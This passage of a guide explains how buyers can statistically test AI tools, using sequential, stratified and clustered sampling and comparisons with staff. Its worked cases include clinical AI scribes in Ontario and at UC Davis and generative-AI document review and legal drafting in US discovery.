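Both papers use tests that remain valid whenever the tester stops. In the simplest kind, a buyer testing for an error rate below 2% might start with a score of 1, multiply it by 1.0153 for each sound output and by 0.25 for each error, and accept the tool if the score reaches 20. Each factor is the probability of that result at an error rate of 0.5% divided by its probability at 2% (0.995/0.98 and 0.005/0.02). A tool whose true rate is 2% or higher has at most a one-in-20 chance of ever reaching 20, however often the buyer checks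 the score. With no errors, a tool passes after 198 outputs, and each error adds about 92 more. The fixed test requires only 149 outputs, but it doesn't allow the buyer to continue after an error.

### Sampling different kinds of work separately

To draw a stratified sample, the buyer divides the population into groups, called strata, and selects items at random from each. This method suits work that includes a small amount of difficult or dangerous material, because an ordinary random sample might contain very little of it.

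Take a firm with 9,000 routine items and 1,000 complex ones. It checks 200 of each and finds 2 errors in the routine items (1%) and 20 in the complex ones (10%). To get the overall rate, it weights each group by its share of the population:

**0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.9%**

Pooling the counts gives the wrong error rate, 5.5% (22 errors in 400 units), because complex items make up half the sample but only a tenth of the work.

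The margin of error must also weight each group by its share of the population, *w*. It is roughly 1.96 times the square root of the sum, over the groups, of *w*²*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, where *p* is the error rate found in the group and *n* is the number of items checked. Here it is 1.3 percentage points either way. If the firm had checked 360 routine and 40 complex items, matching their shares of the work, and found the same error rates, the overall margin would have been almost identical. But the interval for complex items would have run from 4% to 23% instead of from 7% to 15%. With the narrower interval, a firm that allows at most 5% errors in any type of work can rule out the tool for complex items, though it may be acceptable for the rest.

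Buyers may need to check every case of a very rare type. If 50 of a clinic's 10,000 notes record a change in the dose of a blood thinner, a random sample of 200 has more than a one-in-three chance of containing none of them. The clinic can treat those notes as a separate group and check all 50. Five errors among them would add only 0.05 percentage points to the overall error rate, but would mean an alarming 10% error rate on blood thinner doses. In bookkeeping, the danger of an error often depends on the amount, so auditors can use monetary unit sampling, which gives larger amounts a greater chance of selection. The documents that a document review tool discards need their own sample.

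The buyer can also group outputs by the tool's confidence in each one. Bookkeeping products that send doubtful items to a person already make this division. The buyer should sample from both groups, because checking only the doubtful items would miss errors in the high-confidence outputs.

The confidence scores don't have to be accurate for this to work, because the estimate uses only the size of each group and the errors found in it. Choi and colleagues demonstrated this with GPT-5.5's answers to 8,000 multiple-choice questions, grouped by the model's stated confidence. With 200 human marks divided in proportion to group size, the estimate of accuracy was typically off by 2.46 percentage points. Dividing the marks equally raised this to 4.56 points, because it left fewer marks for the largest groups. A simple random sample of 200 would have been off by about 2.8 points, so grouping by confidence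 helped only modestly.

### When errors come in clusters

The formulas so far assume that an error in one output doesn't change the chance of an error in the next, which is often untrue. An AI scribe may make more errors with one doctor's accent, and a bookkeeping tool may misread every invoice from one client's main supplier. Twenty notes from the same doctor then provide less information than one note from each of twenty doctors.

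The usual correction divides the sample size by the design effect:

**Design effect = 1 + ρ × (B − 1)**

*B* is the number of units from each doctor or client. *ρ* (rho), the intraclass correlation, is the share of the variation in errors that comes from differences between doctors or clients. It is 0 if errors fall at random and 1 if each doctor's notes are either all wrong or all right. Statistical software can estimate *ρ* from the marked sample.

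If a buyer samples 20 notes from each of 20 doctors and *ρ* is 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 0.1 × 19, or 2.9, so the 400 notes are equivalent to about 138 independent ones. If 8 of the 400 contain errors, the ordinary Wilson interval is 1.0% to 3.9%, while the corrected one is 0.7% to 5.9%. Anglin recommends reducing the effective sample size further when there are few doctors, which here raises the upper end to 6.3%. In Anglin's simulations, intervals with this fuller correction contained the true error rate close to the intended 95% of the time. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, a different standard correction failed on small clustered samples. They recommend a Bayesian model, for which a buyer would probably want a statistician.

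It is better to avoid the problem when drawing the sample. With two notes from each of 200 doctors, the design effect would be 1.1, and the 400 notes would give as precise an estimate as 364 independent notes. Spreading the sample across more doctors or clients also makes it more likely to include a fault concentrated in a few of them. In the earlier example, where the tool miscoded every foreign-currency payment, a pilot with ten random clients had a 65% chance of including none of the four affected clients. A random sample of 400 transactions from all 100 clients would have about a 2% chance of missing the fault.

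Repeated runs of one input also form a cluster, because the answers tend to be right or wrong together. Language models can answer the same question differently each time, so a tester may run 200 questions five times each and report 1,000 results, but these give less information than 1,000 independent results would. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), which tested models on strategic games, reports that confidence intervals became a median of 4.1 times wider after accounting for trials that shared the same setup. An interval 4.1 times wider has about the precision of one-seventeenth as many independent trials.

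With a fixed budget, a buyer therefore usually learns more from testing more inputs than from repeating runs on the same ones. Repeated runs show whether the tool is consistent, but Arawjo warns that averaging the results hides this. A tool that gets every question right four times out of five has the same average as one that always gets the same 80% of questions right and the rest wrong. Asking each question twice would expose many of the first tool's errors but none of the second's. If the buyer does run each input several times, it should calculate one error rate per input and treat the inputs as the sample.

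### Comparing the tool with people

A buyer who wants to show that a tool is no worse than the buyer's own staff needs more than a finding of no significant difference, because a small test rarely finds one. If staff and tool each make 5 errors in 100 items, the observed difference is zero, but the tool's true error rate could still be about five percentage points higher.

Instead, the buyer sets a margin, the largest disadvantage it would accept, and tests whether the true difference is smaller. If both error rates are about *p* and the margin is *d*, the number of items needed in each group is roughly:

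**n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 2p(1 − p) / d²**

The 1.645 limits to 5% the chance of wrongly accepting a tool that is worse than the staff by the full margin. The 0.842 gives a tool that is exactly as good as the staff an 80% chance of passing. For error rates near 5% and a margin of two points, *n* is about 1,470 per group, or 2,940 outputs to mark. A one-point margin requires four times as many. If the tool's error rate is 4% and the staff's is 5%, about 590 per group is enough for the two-point margin.

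Giving both the same items reduces the work because, as in the paired comparison of two products, only the items on which exactly one of them erred count. If half the errors are shared, the two disagree on about 5% of items, and the number needed falls to:

**(1.645 + 0.842)² × 0.05 / 0.02² ≈ 770**

The buyer marks two outputs for each item, so the total is about 1,540 instead of 2,940. Suppose the tool got 21 of the 770 items wrong that the staff got right, and the staff got 18 wrong that the tool got right. The tool's error rate is then 0.4 percentage points higher, and the one-sided upper bound on the difference is (3 + 1.645 × √39) / 770, or about 1.7 points. This is below the two-point margin, so the tool passes. The test should include enough different staff, because two unusually careful bookkeepers would be a poor baseline for a firm of fifty.

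### Supported, refuted or undecided

A sample can support a vendor's claim, refute it or leave it undecided. If the vendor claims an error rate below 2% and the buyer checks a random sample of 400 independent outputs, the Wilson interval can lead to any of these three results, depending on how many errors the buyer finds.

| Errors in 400 | 95% interval | Claim of "below 2%" |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1% to 1.8% | Supported, because the whole interval is below 2% |
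| 8 | 1.0% to 3.9% | Undecided, because the interval includes rates on both sides of 2% |
| 16 | 2.5% to 6.4% | Refuted, because the whole interval is above 2% |

A vendor can fail an acceptance test even if its claimed error rate is accurate. If the rule allowed no errors, one error in 149 outputs is a fail, but the confidence interval for the error rate runs from 0.1% to 3.7%, so the claim may still be true. The buyer can decline to buy because the claim remains unproved, but it shouldn't tell the vendor or other buyers that the claim was false.

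The buyer's sample can support or refute the vendor's claim only for the version of the tool and the kinds of work the buyer tested, so a refuted claim may still be true of the work the vendor tested.

Marking more outputs will settle some undecided results, but it takes a long time when the true rate is close to the limit. A buyer would need to mark more than 4,000 outputs to have an 80% chance of showing that a tool with a true error rate of 1.5% is below a 2% limit. At ten minutes each, that is over 700 hours of work. The buyer should therefore decide before the test begins what it will do if the result is unclear. It might use the tool only for low-risk work or add a second reviewer until it has marked enough outputs to know.

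## Testing a clinical note-writing tool

Ontario's government and the health system of the University of California, Davis, both tested AI scribes before offering them widely. Ontario gave every vendor the same conversations to write up, but used only two conversations. UC Davis used hundreds of real visits, but the doctors marked drafts of their own visits, mostly from memory. A clinic can design a better test by combining features of both.

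### Ontario's tender

Supply Ontario, the province's procurement agency, wanted a list of approved scribes that doctors and other health professionals could buy. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) describes how the agency chose them. Vendors first declared that their products met certain requirements, such as generating comprehensive notes. Supply Ontario then scored the products out of 530 points and approved those with at least 371.

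The accuracy of the notes was worth 20 points, or 4% of the total. A vendor's presence in Ontario, including the location of its headquarters, was worth 159 points, or 30%. Accuracy had no minimum mark, so a vendor could score zero for it and still earn up to 510 points. The 20 approved vendors averaged 12 out of 20 for accuracy.

To test accuracy, Supply Ontario sent every vendor the same two recordings of simulated consultations. The vendors ran their own software offline and sent back the notes, with a signed statement that nobody had edited them. Medical professionals from two provincial health organisations then judged whether the notes were accurate and complete.

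All 20 approved products made errors. Nine added details nobody had mentioned, such as a referral for therapy or the statement "no masses found". Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed. Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two notes.

The auditor general recommended that future tenders give accuracy, security and bias more weight and set minimum marks for them. Supply Ontario agreed to set minimum marks but rejected the heavier weights, saying the existing ones were appropriate once the mandatory requirements were included. The minimum marks are the more important change, because even if accuracy had been worth 20% of the score, a vendor with a zero for accuracy could have earned up to 80% overall, above the pass mark of 70%.

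Some critics thought the audit was unfair to the products. Will Falk, a consultant quoted in Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes* (2026), said it was "not news" that scribes from 2024 hallucinated, and that every serious user has clinicians review the notes. According to Canadian HR Reporter's *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate*, the responsible minister stressed that the errors occurred in testing, not during appointments.

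Falk is right that the results are weak evidence about today's products. But Supply Ontario approved the vendors after seeing those results, and its *Tender-20123* shows that the arrangement runs until April 2028. A clinic that buys from the list in 2027 would still be relying on those tests. In Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run*, two family doctors who use scribes argue that the hallucinations were not the main finding. The doctors were more concerned that Supply Ontario had relied on vendors' own statements without independent checks. A later national programme did include live demonstrations, according to the C.D. Howe Institute's *Scaling Up* (2026).

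### What two recordings can establish

A wrong drug in one note proves that the product can make that error, but a buyer can learn almost nothing from two notes about how often it does. A product with errors in 78% of its notes would still have a 5% chance of producing error-free notes for both recordings.

The 60% result for drugs is the share of products that got the drug wrong, not the share of visits in which scribes do so. All the products processed the same two conversations. If one recording contained a drug name that is easy to mishear, most products could have failed on it and still done well on other conversations. Testing another 20 vendors would not have helped, because there would still have been only two conversations.

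The audit gives enough information to calculate how many notes missed mental health details. Six products missed details in both notes and 11 missed them in only one, so 23 of the 40 notes (58%) had such omissions, though the notes covered only two simulated patients.

Letting vendors generate the notes offline made the results less reliable. A vendor could have run each recording several times and submitted the best note. If a scribe gets a drug wrong in 40% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, it has a 6% chance of getting it wrong three times in a row. The auditor general raised this risk but did not report that any vendor had done this.

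Two recordings can still work as a screening test if failing has consequences. Suppose a wrong drug in either note disqualifies the product. A product that makes this error in 2% of notes would fail only 4% of the time, while one that makes it in 30% of notes would fail about half the time. Under that rule, Supply Ontario would have rejected 12 of the 20 vendors it approved.

### The UC Davis pilot

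In July and August 2024, 31 physicians at UC Davis used a scribe to draft 7,545 notes. Taylor and colleagues asked each physician to mark ten drafts on each of two days, which would have produced 620 marked drafts. They received 356, with a median of 11 per physician. The median time to fill in the survey was 38 seconds, which may not include reading the draft.

| Finding | Drafts | Share of 356 | 95% interval |
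|---|---|---|---|
| At least one error of any kind | 114 | 32.0% | 27.4% to 37.0% |
| Omission | 64 | 18.0% | 14.3% to 22.3% |
| Hallucination (nobody discussed it) | 41 | 11.5% | 8.6% to 15.3% |
| Real information included or attributed wrongly | 33 | 9.3% | 6.7% to 12.7% |
| At least one potentially serious error | 19 | 5.3% | 3.4% to 8.2% |

These intervals treat the drafts as independent, although each physician marked about a dozen of them. With an assumed intraclass correlation of 0.1, the interval for serious errors widens to roughly 2.8% to 9.8%. If the marked drafts were typical, about 400 of the 7,545 drafts contained a potentially serious error before the physicians edited them.

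Omissions were the most common error, but hallucinations were more likely to be serious. The physicians gave one of the two highest severity grades to 9 of the 41 hallucinations and 7 of the 64 omissions.

Taylor and colleagues describe 94.7% of the drafts as free from significant errors, but only 68% had no recorded error. A vendor could advertise the higher figure, much as Pieces Technologies advertised its rate of severe hallucinations. Even the 68% may be too high, because the published counts group errors of severity 0 with drafts that had no error. One error rated severity 0 was advice on substance abuse that the doctor never gave.

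Each draft in the pilot also received a quality score out of 4, and the median was 4.0. But a draft with one error of the worst grade would still score 3. Only 11 drafts scored below 3, so at least 8 of the 19 with a serious error scored 3 or more. A clinic should therefore base its decision on the number of serious errors and ignore the average score.

### Volunteers who mark their own notes

The physicians had volunteered to try the scribe early, so they may have been more patient with it than their colleagues would be. They also returned only 57% of the requested surveys. A doctor running late after a complicated visit is probably more likely to skip the survey, and complicated visits may well produce worse drafts. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that both problems could have biased the results.

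Having the physicians mark the drafts from their own visits helps because they know what they saw during the examination, even if they never said it aloud. But they marked the drafts a median of 3.9 hours after the visit, often after seeing other patients. A physician who has forgotten that a patient mentioned weight loss won't notice that the draft leaves it out.

Each physician also worked alone when grading the severity of errors. A false statement that the patient was taking methadone, an opioid, received a 3, and a false statement that the patient had diabetes received a 4. Another physician might reasonably have reversed those grades, which would have changed the count of serious errors. Taylor and colleagues suggest that future studies have several reviewers compare each draft with a transcript.

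### Why the share of edited words is a weak measure

The vendor at UC Davis also reported how much of each note the physicians changed. Among the 960 notes for which it could supply the figure, physicians changed a median of 9.0% of the words and left 14.9% of the notes unedited. Vendors can produce these figures automatically, so a clinic will probably see them in a sales presentation, but the figures do not measure errors. A doctor who corrects 5 mg to 50 mg changes one word, or 0.3% of a 300-word note, while rewriting an accurate 60-word paragraph in the doctor's own style can change 20% of the same note.

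In the pilot, ear, nose and throat specialists changed a median of 34.4% of the words in the scribe's drafts, while family doctors changed 8.3%. Yet the specialists gave a perfect quality score to all 26 drafts they marked, while the family doctors' scores went as low as 1.8. A buyer who judged the scribe by how much doctors edited its drafts would have concluded that it did worst in ear, nose and throat, the only specialty where nobody reported an error. The specialists may have been adding findings or adjusting the style, though only three of them took part.

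A pilot in Hawaii, described in *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, has similar weaknesses. Clinicians rated 494 of their own notes, out of more than 25,600, and said that 83.6% needed changes to less than a quarter of the text. They gave 86.6% of the rated notes one of the top two marks for accuracy, but gave only 40.5% the highest mark. A buyer can't tell from the ratings whether the notes that missed the highest mark contained a clumsy phrase or a wrong dose.

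### What NHS England requires of buyers

The auditor general held up England as an example because the National Health Service (NHS) had told its organisations to use only scribes registered as medical devices. That requirement changed in July 2026. MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), guidance from the British medicines and devices regulator, explains that a scribe is not a medical device if it only summarises a conversation for a clinician to review. The same software becomes a device if its maker claims it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning". Devices in the lowest class don't need certification by an outside body, so meeting the old requirement was weaker evidence of accuracy than it may have sounded.

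The Royal College of Physicians' *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision* warns that responsibility for errors will now fall more heavily on clinicians and hospitals. Buyers can't pass this responsibility on by choosing a supplier from NHS England's *Ambient Voice Technology Self-Certified Supplier Registry*, which named 30 suppliers in October 2026 but leaves all assurance and decisions to the local organisation.

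NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, revised in July 2026, requires those organisations to have a clinical safety case, a hazard log and a data protection assessment. They should also obtain the supplier's own safety documents. A pilot can last up to four months and does not exempt the supplier from the rules. Users must review and approve outputs before anyone acts on them. The buyer must also collect and analyse monitoring data independently of the manufacturer, so a vendor's report on edited words would not be enough.

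The guidance tells buyers to define their own measures of accuracy. The test below is one way to do that and should fit within the four-month limit.

### Start with scripted visits

Before recording any patients, the clinic can have staff act out about ten visits. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* (Ha, Choon-Kon-Yune and colleagues, 2025) is a good model for this test. The researchers tested six scribes on four recorded consultations, each with a word-for-word transcript and a note written by doctors. They added background noise, interruptions and extra speakers, and ran the software themselves, which avoids the weakness in Ontario's test.

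None of the six scribes was consistently free of errors. Some produced excellent notes from flawed transcripts, and others produced poorer notes from good ones, so the clinic has to mark the note as well as the transcript. It should also write its own scripts, because vendors could practise on recordings like those Ha and colleagues used, which came from a public examination website.

The scripts should include situations likely to cause serious errors, such as two drugs with similar names, a relative's illness, or a diagnosis that the doctor considers and rejects. Staff should act out the scripts in an ordinary consulting room with the microphone the clinic plans to use. The clinic should leave these hand-picked cases out of the error rate.

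### Record real visits with consent

Next, the clinic draws a random sample of real visits, spread across as many doctors as possible. The sample should include doctors who did not volunteer and every type of visit for which the clinic plans to use the scribe.

According to Digital Health's *NHSE publishes fresh guidance on safe use of ambient scribes* (2026), NHS England does not require explicit consent to use a scribe in a patient's own care, though it considers transparency essential. Keeping recordings for other people to hear is a further use, so the clinic should ask patients for permission and have its data protection adviser check the legal basis. It should also arrange storage in advance, because a vendor may delete recordings quickly. In the Hawaii pilot, the vendor deleted them after 30 days.

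Patients must be able to refuse recording without losing their appointment. A participant at the C.D. Howe Institute meeting described a physician who declined to see a patient for refusing a scribe. The clinic should count refusals by type of visit, since patients may be least willing to be recorded when they discuss mental health. Ontario's approved products left out the most on that subject. If many of those patients refuse, the measured error rate won't cover them, and the clinic will have to rely on scripted visits to test the tool on mental health conversations.

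### Accents and interpreters

NHS England warns that scribes may do worse with some accents, speech disorders, and people speaking English as a second language. It tells buyers to confirm that the product works for patients and staff with different accents. Ontario asked vendors to describe how they controlled bias but did not require test results.

Visits with an interpreter need particular care. In *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues (2026) acted out five visits in Spanish and English in which the interpreter made 20 deliberate mistakes. One scribe's notes included 11 of the mistakes and the other's included 12. Mistakes in translating the patient's words were the most likely to reach the notes, with 8 of 10 in one scribe's notes and all 10 in the other's.

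In one visit, the doctor asked about black stools or bright red blood, both possible signs of bleeding. The interpreter asked only about the red blood, and the patient said no. Both scribes wrote that the patient had neither. A doctor who spoke no Spanish would have accepted that sentence, so a pilot in which doctors mark their own notes would have missed the error.

The scribe shouldn't be blamed for every interpreter mistake that reaches the note, because the same doctor writing by hand would probably have repeated it. When the interpreter left out a child's wheezing, one scribe picked it up from the original Spanish, which the doctor could not have done. The clinic should therefore have a bilingual reviewer listen to these visits and record whether each error began with the interpreter or the software. The August 2025 study included only 20 planted mistakes, so it can't show how often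 such errors occur in practice.

If interpreted visits make up 5% of the clinic's work, a random sample of 234 visits would include only about 12, so the clinic should sample interpreted visits separately, taking perhaps 60. If 6 of those 60 drafts contained a serious error, the confidence interval for the error rate would run from about 5% to 20%, which is wide but enough to justify caution.

### Medication lists

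Markers should check each medicine's name, strength, form, dose and purpose separately. In *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, pharmacists recorded 100 simulated medication histories with camera glasses. The AI scribe got 98% of all details right when it received video and sound, and 81% when it received only sound. For strength and form, its accuracy fell from 97% with video to 28% without it.

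Most of the additional errors were omissions, probably because the details were on the packaging and nobody read them aloud. The researchers had also refined the scribe's instructions using video, so a product designed for audio might do better. A clinic can reduce the problem by having staff read labels aloud or by importing the medication list from the pharmacy record. The clinic's marking guide should distinguish details the scribe missed from details nobody said, because a different scribe would fix only the first kind of omission.

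The reference list needs checking as well. When a second pharmacist reviewed the reference lists in that study, 45 entries went to a third reviewer, who corrected 11.

### Have markers listen to the recording

Two clinicians who did not see the patient should compare the unedited draft with the recording, and a third should settle any disagreements. A transcript can help them find a passage, but if the software misheard a drug name, the transcript may contain the same mistake as the note. The treating doctor should answer questions that the recording can't settle. But if the draft says "no masses found" and nobody said this during the visit, the software made it up, even if the doctor examined the patient in silence and found none.

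This takes much longer than the 38-second survey. At 25 minutes per draft, including a 15-minute recording, two markers would need 195 hours between them for 234 visits. If the second marker checks only a random third of the drafts, the total falls to about 130 hours. Even that may be too much work for a small clinic, but several clinics that use the same product could share it, as long as each contributes its own visits.

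The clinic should also keep the signed version of each note. Markers can then measure the catch rate under ordinary conditions by checking whether each error in the draft is still in the signed version. If they find a serious error in a signed note, they must tell the doctor immediately so that someone can correct the patient's record. The estimate will be rough because serious errors are rare. If doctors corrected four of six, the true catch rate could be from about 30% to 90%.

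### Set the limits by severity

Suppose a group of clinics finds serious errors in 2% of its doctors' own notes and estimates a catch rate of 60%, so the scribe may make serious errors in at most 5% of drafts. The clinics record nine visits for each of their 26 doctors, or 234 in total. Before marking begins, they set these limits using exact one-sided tests at 95% confidence.

| Severity grade | Example | Limit on drafts with such an error | Most allowed in 234 drafts |
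|---|---|---|---|
| Serious | Wrong dose, or no mention of a scan the doctor discussed | Below 5% | 6 |
| Moderate | Wrong date for a blood test | Below 15% | 25 |
| Minor | Irrelevant detail about the patient | None, but markers count them | Any number |

A scribe with serious errors in 2% of its drafts would meet the first limit about 81% of the time. One with the 5.3% rate found at UC Davis would meet it about 3% of the time. If errors are likely to cluster by doctor, the clinics need a larger sample.

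The clinics also need a rule for when the scribe passes overall but does badly on one group of visits. If it makes serious errors in 6 of 60 interpreted visits, for example, they could have doctors write the notes for all interpreted visits and use the scribe for other visits. They could test it again on interpreted visits after the vendor has worked on the problem.

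## Testing document review and legal drafting tools

For more than a decade, litigators have been estimating how much their document review software misses. During discovery, each side in a US lawsuit must hand over the relevant documents that the other side requests. The opponent sees only what it receives, and if it suspects that something is missing, the lawyers who ran the search may have to defend what they held back. The law requires a reasonable search, not a perfect one. A random sample of the rejected documents provides the most direct evidence of how much the search missed.

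Research memos and briefs have no comparable tradition of testing, though parts of the method carry over.

### From keyword searches to language models

Lawyers can be poor judges of what a search has missed. *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, by Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, describes a 1985 study by Blair and Maron in which experienced lawyers believed their keyword searches had found at least 75% of the relevant documents, when they had found about 20%. Reviewers can also miss relevant documents when they read every document. In a 2011 study that the article cites, human reviewers missed between 20% and 75% of the relevant documents. Three of the article's five authors work for Relativity, which sells review software, but Relativity did not conduct either study.

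In technology-assisted review (TAR), software learns from lawyers' decisions on some of the documents and ranks the rest. A federal court in New York first approved the method in 2012, in *Da Silva Moore*, partly because of the quality checks that the party using it planned to run. Newer tools use a language model, which follows a written description of what counts as relevant. *Beyond the Bar*, an early study of GPT-4 in a live case, gave the model instructions like those attorneys already write for human reviewers.

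### Estimating what the tool missed

Suppose a tool sorts 100,000 documents and selects 5,000 as relevant. Lawyers check a random sample of those and find that 80% are relevant, so the tool has found about 4,000 relevant documents. They then check 1,500 of the 95,000 documents it discarded and find 30 relevant ones. The elusion rate, the share of discarded documents that were relevant, is therefore 2%. At that rate, the tool missed about 1,900 relevant documents. It found about 4,000 of the 5,900 relevant documents, which is a recall of 68%. Its accuracy is 97%, but a tool that selected nothing would have been 94% accurate.

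The elusion rate is based on only 30 relevant documents found in the sample, and its 95% Wilson interval runs from 1.4% to 2.8%. Across 95,000 documents, that is between about 1,330 and 2,660 missed relevant documents.

| Elusion rate | Relevant documents missed | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4% (low end) | 1,330 | 75% |
| 2.0% (estimate) | 1,900 | 68% |
| 2.8% (high end) | 2,700 | 60% |

The 80% is also an estimate, but its uncertainty matters much less. If it came from a sample of 400 selected documents, that uncertainty would move recall by only about one point either way. Most of the marking time should therefore go to the discarded documents.

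Recall is harder to estimate when relevant documents are rare. In an example from Ahmadia and colleagues, 2% of 500,000 documents are relevant, and the tool selects 8,500. Lawyers check 1,500 of the discarded documents and find ten relevant ones. The estimated recall is 67%, with an interval from 41% to 83%. The interval is wide partly because the calculation subtracts the missed documents from an assumed total of 10,000 relevant ones. If the lawyers also sampled the selected documents and confirmed that about 6,700 were relevant, they could calculate recall as in the first example, and the interval would narrow to about 53% to 80%.

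Lawyers should also read the missed documents for patterns. If all 30 are near-copies of emails that the tool selected, the opponent has lost little. If several concern a side agreement that appears nowhere in the selected documents, the instructions probably have a gap, regardless of recall.

### A quality check that reported 100%

In June 2026, the law firm Redgrave published a comparison of two reviews of the same 45,004 documents from an archive on the opioid industry. One used Relativity aiR, a generative AI tool, and the other used older TAR software and a team of 24 reviewers. An expert marked a random sample of 1,000 documents without seeing either result and found 73 relevant ones. The AI tool had selected 64 of them (88%) and the conventional review 47 (64%). The AI review took one lawyer 18 hours, while the conventional review took 1,123 hours.

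The conventional team's own quality check had reported a recall of 100%. Cameron's *Gen AI TAR* explains that the team had sampled, in the standard way, the documents it set aside, which could not detect relevant documents that reviewers had read and wrongly rejected. Most of the misses were of this kind. The software had put about 71 of the 73 relevant documents in front of the reviewers, who rejected 24 of them. The sample therefore has to cover everything the firm does not plan to hand over, whether a person or the software rejected it.

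Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, reanalysed the data and objected to the headline comparison because the AI tool made its decisions alone, whereas the conventional review handed over only documents that both the software and the reviewers had selected. If the same reviewers made the final decisions in both, recall would be 59.5% for the AI tool and 64% for the conventional review. If the software decided alone in both, recall would be 88% for the AI tool and 97.2% for the older software.

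The objection is sound, but the 97.2% is less impressive than it looks, because the older software reached it by selecting 34,409 documents, about three-quarters of the collection, while the AI tool selected less than a quarter. Another older method is a stronger challenge to the AI tool, because it roughly matched the tool's results after learning from 2,000 of the reviewers' decisions. Cormack and Grossman developed that method themselves, so a buyer may want to see someone else repeat the result.

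Recall also depends on who judges relevance. The reviewers rejected 34% of the documents that the expert considered relevant, so no tool whose selections they had to approve could have exceeded about 66% recall. After seeing the AI tool's reasoning on documents he had marked irrelevant, the expert reclassified ten as relevant and six as borderline. Nobody tested whether similar reasoning would change his mind about documents he had marked relevant. Cameron points out that the tool may have corrected him or merely persuaded him, and the study can't show which.

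### What courts and protocols required in 2026

US lawyers must make a reasonable inquiry before certifying that their discovery responses are complete, but they don't always have to show the other side their test results. In *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, decided in June 2026, LinkedIn used Relativity aiR to make the final relevance decisions, and people checked samples from each category. The plaintiffs asked for the elusion estimates and error rate. *When the AI Is the Reviewer* (Berman, Ghavi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the court refused because the plaintiffs had not identified a specific deficiency in what LinkedIn produced. They had pointed only to the size of the collection, 204,444 documents, according to *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles* (Toal, Chepiga and Gotler, 2026).

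DLA Piper's *Court greenlights generative AI for document review* (2026) calls *Schulte* the first federal decision to accept generative AI for final relevance decisions. But the plaintiffs never challenged that use, and the order doesn't bind other courts or address whether the tool worked well.

The court also let LinkedIn narrow the collection with 25 search terms before the AI review. This is common, but it can hide missed documents. If the search terms keep 80% of the relevant documents and the tool finds 85% of those, the whole process finds only 68%, but a test run only on the documents the search terms kept would measure 85%.

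Parties can agree to disclose more. A week after *Schulte*, a judge in the same district entered a negotiated protocol in *James v. Cerebras*. According to eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026), it requires each party to disclose the model, its version and all prompts, and to report prompt changes within three business days. Each party must also sample the documents that the AI rejected, at 95% confidence with a margin of error of two percentage points, and the parties expect an elusion rate of no more than 3%.

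A two-point margin is less demanding than it sounds because the required sample size depends on the share of relevant documents the parties expect to find. The margin requires 2,401 documents under the usual cautious assumption that half are relevant, but only about 280 if the parties expect an elusion rate near 3%. Parties should therefore agree on the number of documents as well as the margin.

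The 3% limit can also let a poor review pass. In the Redgrave sample, the conventional review rejected about 880 of the 1,000 documents, and 26 of the rejected documents were relevant. Its elusion rate was just under 3%, so it would have met the limit despite missing more than a third of the relevant documents. In a collection where only 2% of documents are relevant, a tool that selected nothing would pass.

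Recall is a better measure to negotiate. A protocol in *EEOC v. Tesla*, quoted in TransPerfect Legal's *EEOC v. Tesla, Inc*, calls for a statistically sound method of determining it. A party that wants such figures should ask for them early, because they may be hard to get later. Minerva26's *You Can’t Compel What You Didn’t Negotiate* (2026) argues that the *Schulte* plaintiffs filed a motion for much of what the *Cerebras* parties had agreed to disclose, and failed to get it.

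### Testing a review tool before relying on it

A firm can test a language model's instructions on a random sample before it pays to run the tool on the whole collection. Ahmadia and colleagues recommend that the person who writes the instructions should not see the sample, since they could tailor the instructions to it. Qualified reviewers mark the documents without knowing the tool's decisions. They then recheck the documents on which they and the tool disagree, and log every mark they change. Rechecking only disagreements tends to favour the tool, so the firm should report recall before and after those changes.

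Ahmadia and colleagues suggest sampling about 1,000 documents if relevant ones are common enough. In the example of 100,000 documents, that sample would contain about 59 relevant ones, so the margin of error on recall would be about 12 points either way. To guarantee a margin of five points, the sample would need about 385 relevant documents, or roughly 6,500 documents in total.

The firm should test again at the end, because lawyers may have overridden some of the tool's decisions. It also needs to retest if the instructions, the model or the kind of document changes. A firm that is still choosing a tool can use the documents from a closed case, but it should have lawyers mark a fresh sample instead of treating the old decisions as correct.

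### Checking memos and briefs by proposition

The Redgrave comparison tested only yes-or-no decisions. Cameron notes that the same software licence also covers summaries and case narratives, which the study did not test. A firm can estimate how often a tool makes drafting mistakes by sampling from many of its drafts. Williams argues that statistical methods don't apply to drafting, because a generated document is a single piece of writing and not part of a fixed collection. That argument holds only for a particular brief, since a low average error rate can't show that its citations are sound.

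The best unit to sample is the legal proposition, which is what Taranukhin and Shwartz call a consequential claim. A sample of whole memos treats one mistake the same as ten, while a sample of citations leaves out legal statements with no citation. For each proposition, a lawyer asks four questions:

- Does the authority exist, including any quotation and page reference?
- Does it say what the draft claims?
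- Is it still good law on the relevant date?
- Does it apply in this jurisdiction, to these facts and at this stage of the case?

Some failures on the last question are easy to overlook. Taranukhin and Shwartz list drafts that present a dissent or a trial court's ruling as controlling law, and drafts that ignore the burden of proof. They would not count a losing argument as an error if the draft labels it as an argument, states current law correctly and discloses contrary authority.

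In this invented example, a firm lists the 1,000 propositions in 40 memos and draws 200 at random. One cites a case that does not exist, seven cite a real source that does not support them, two rely on superseded law, and two on law from the wrong jurisdiction. The error rate is 6%, with a confidence interval from about 3.5% to 10%, or somewhat wider if errors cluster by memo. Checking only for invented cases would have given a rate of 0.5%. If errors were independent, a 6% rate per proposition would mean that about four in five memos with 25 propositions contained at least one error.

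### What software can check

Williams considers citation checking a defined task for which lawyers already have adequate tools. The other questions depend more on legal judgment.

| Question | What software can do | What a lawyer has to decide |
|---|---|---|
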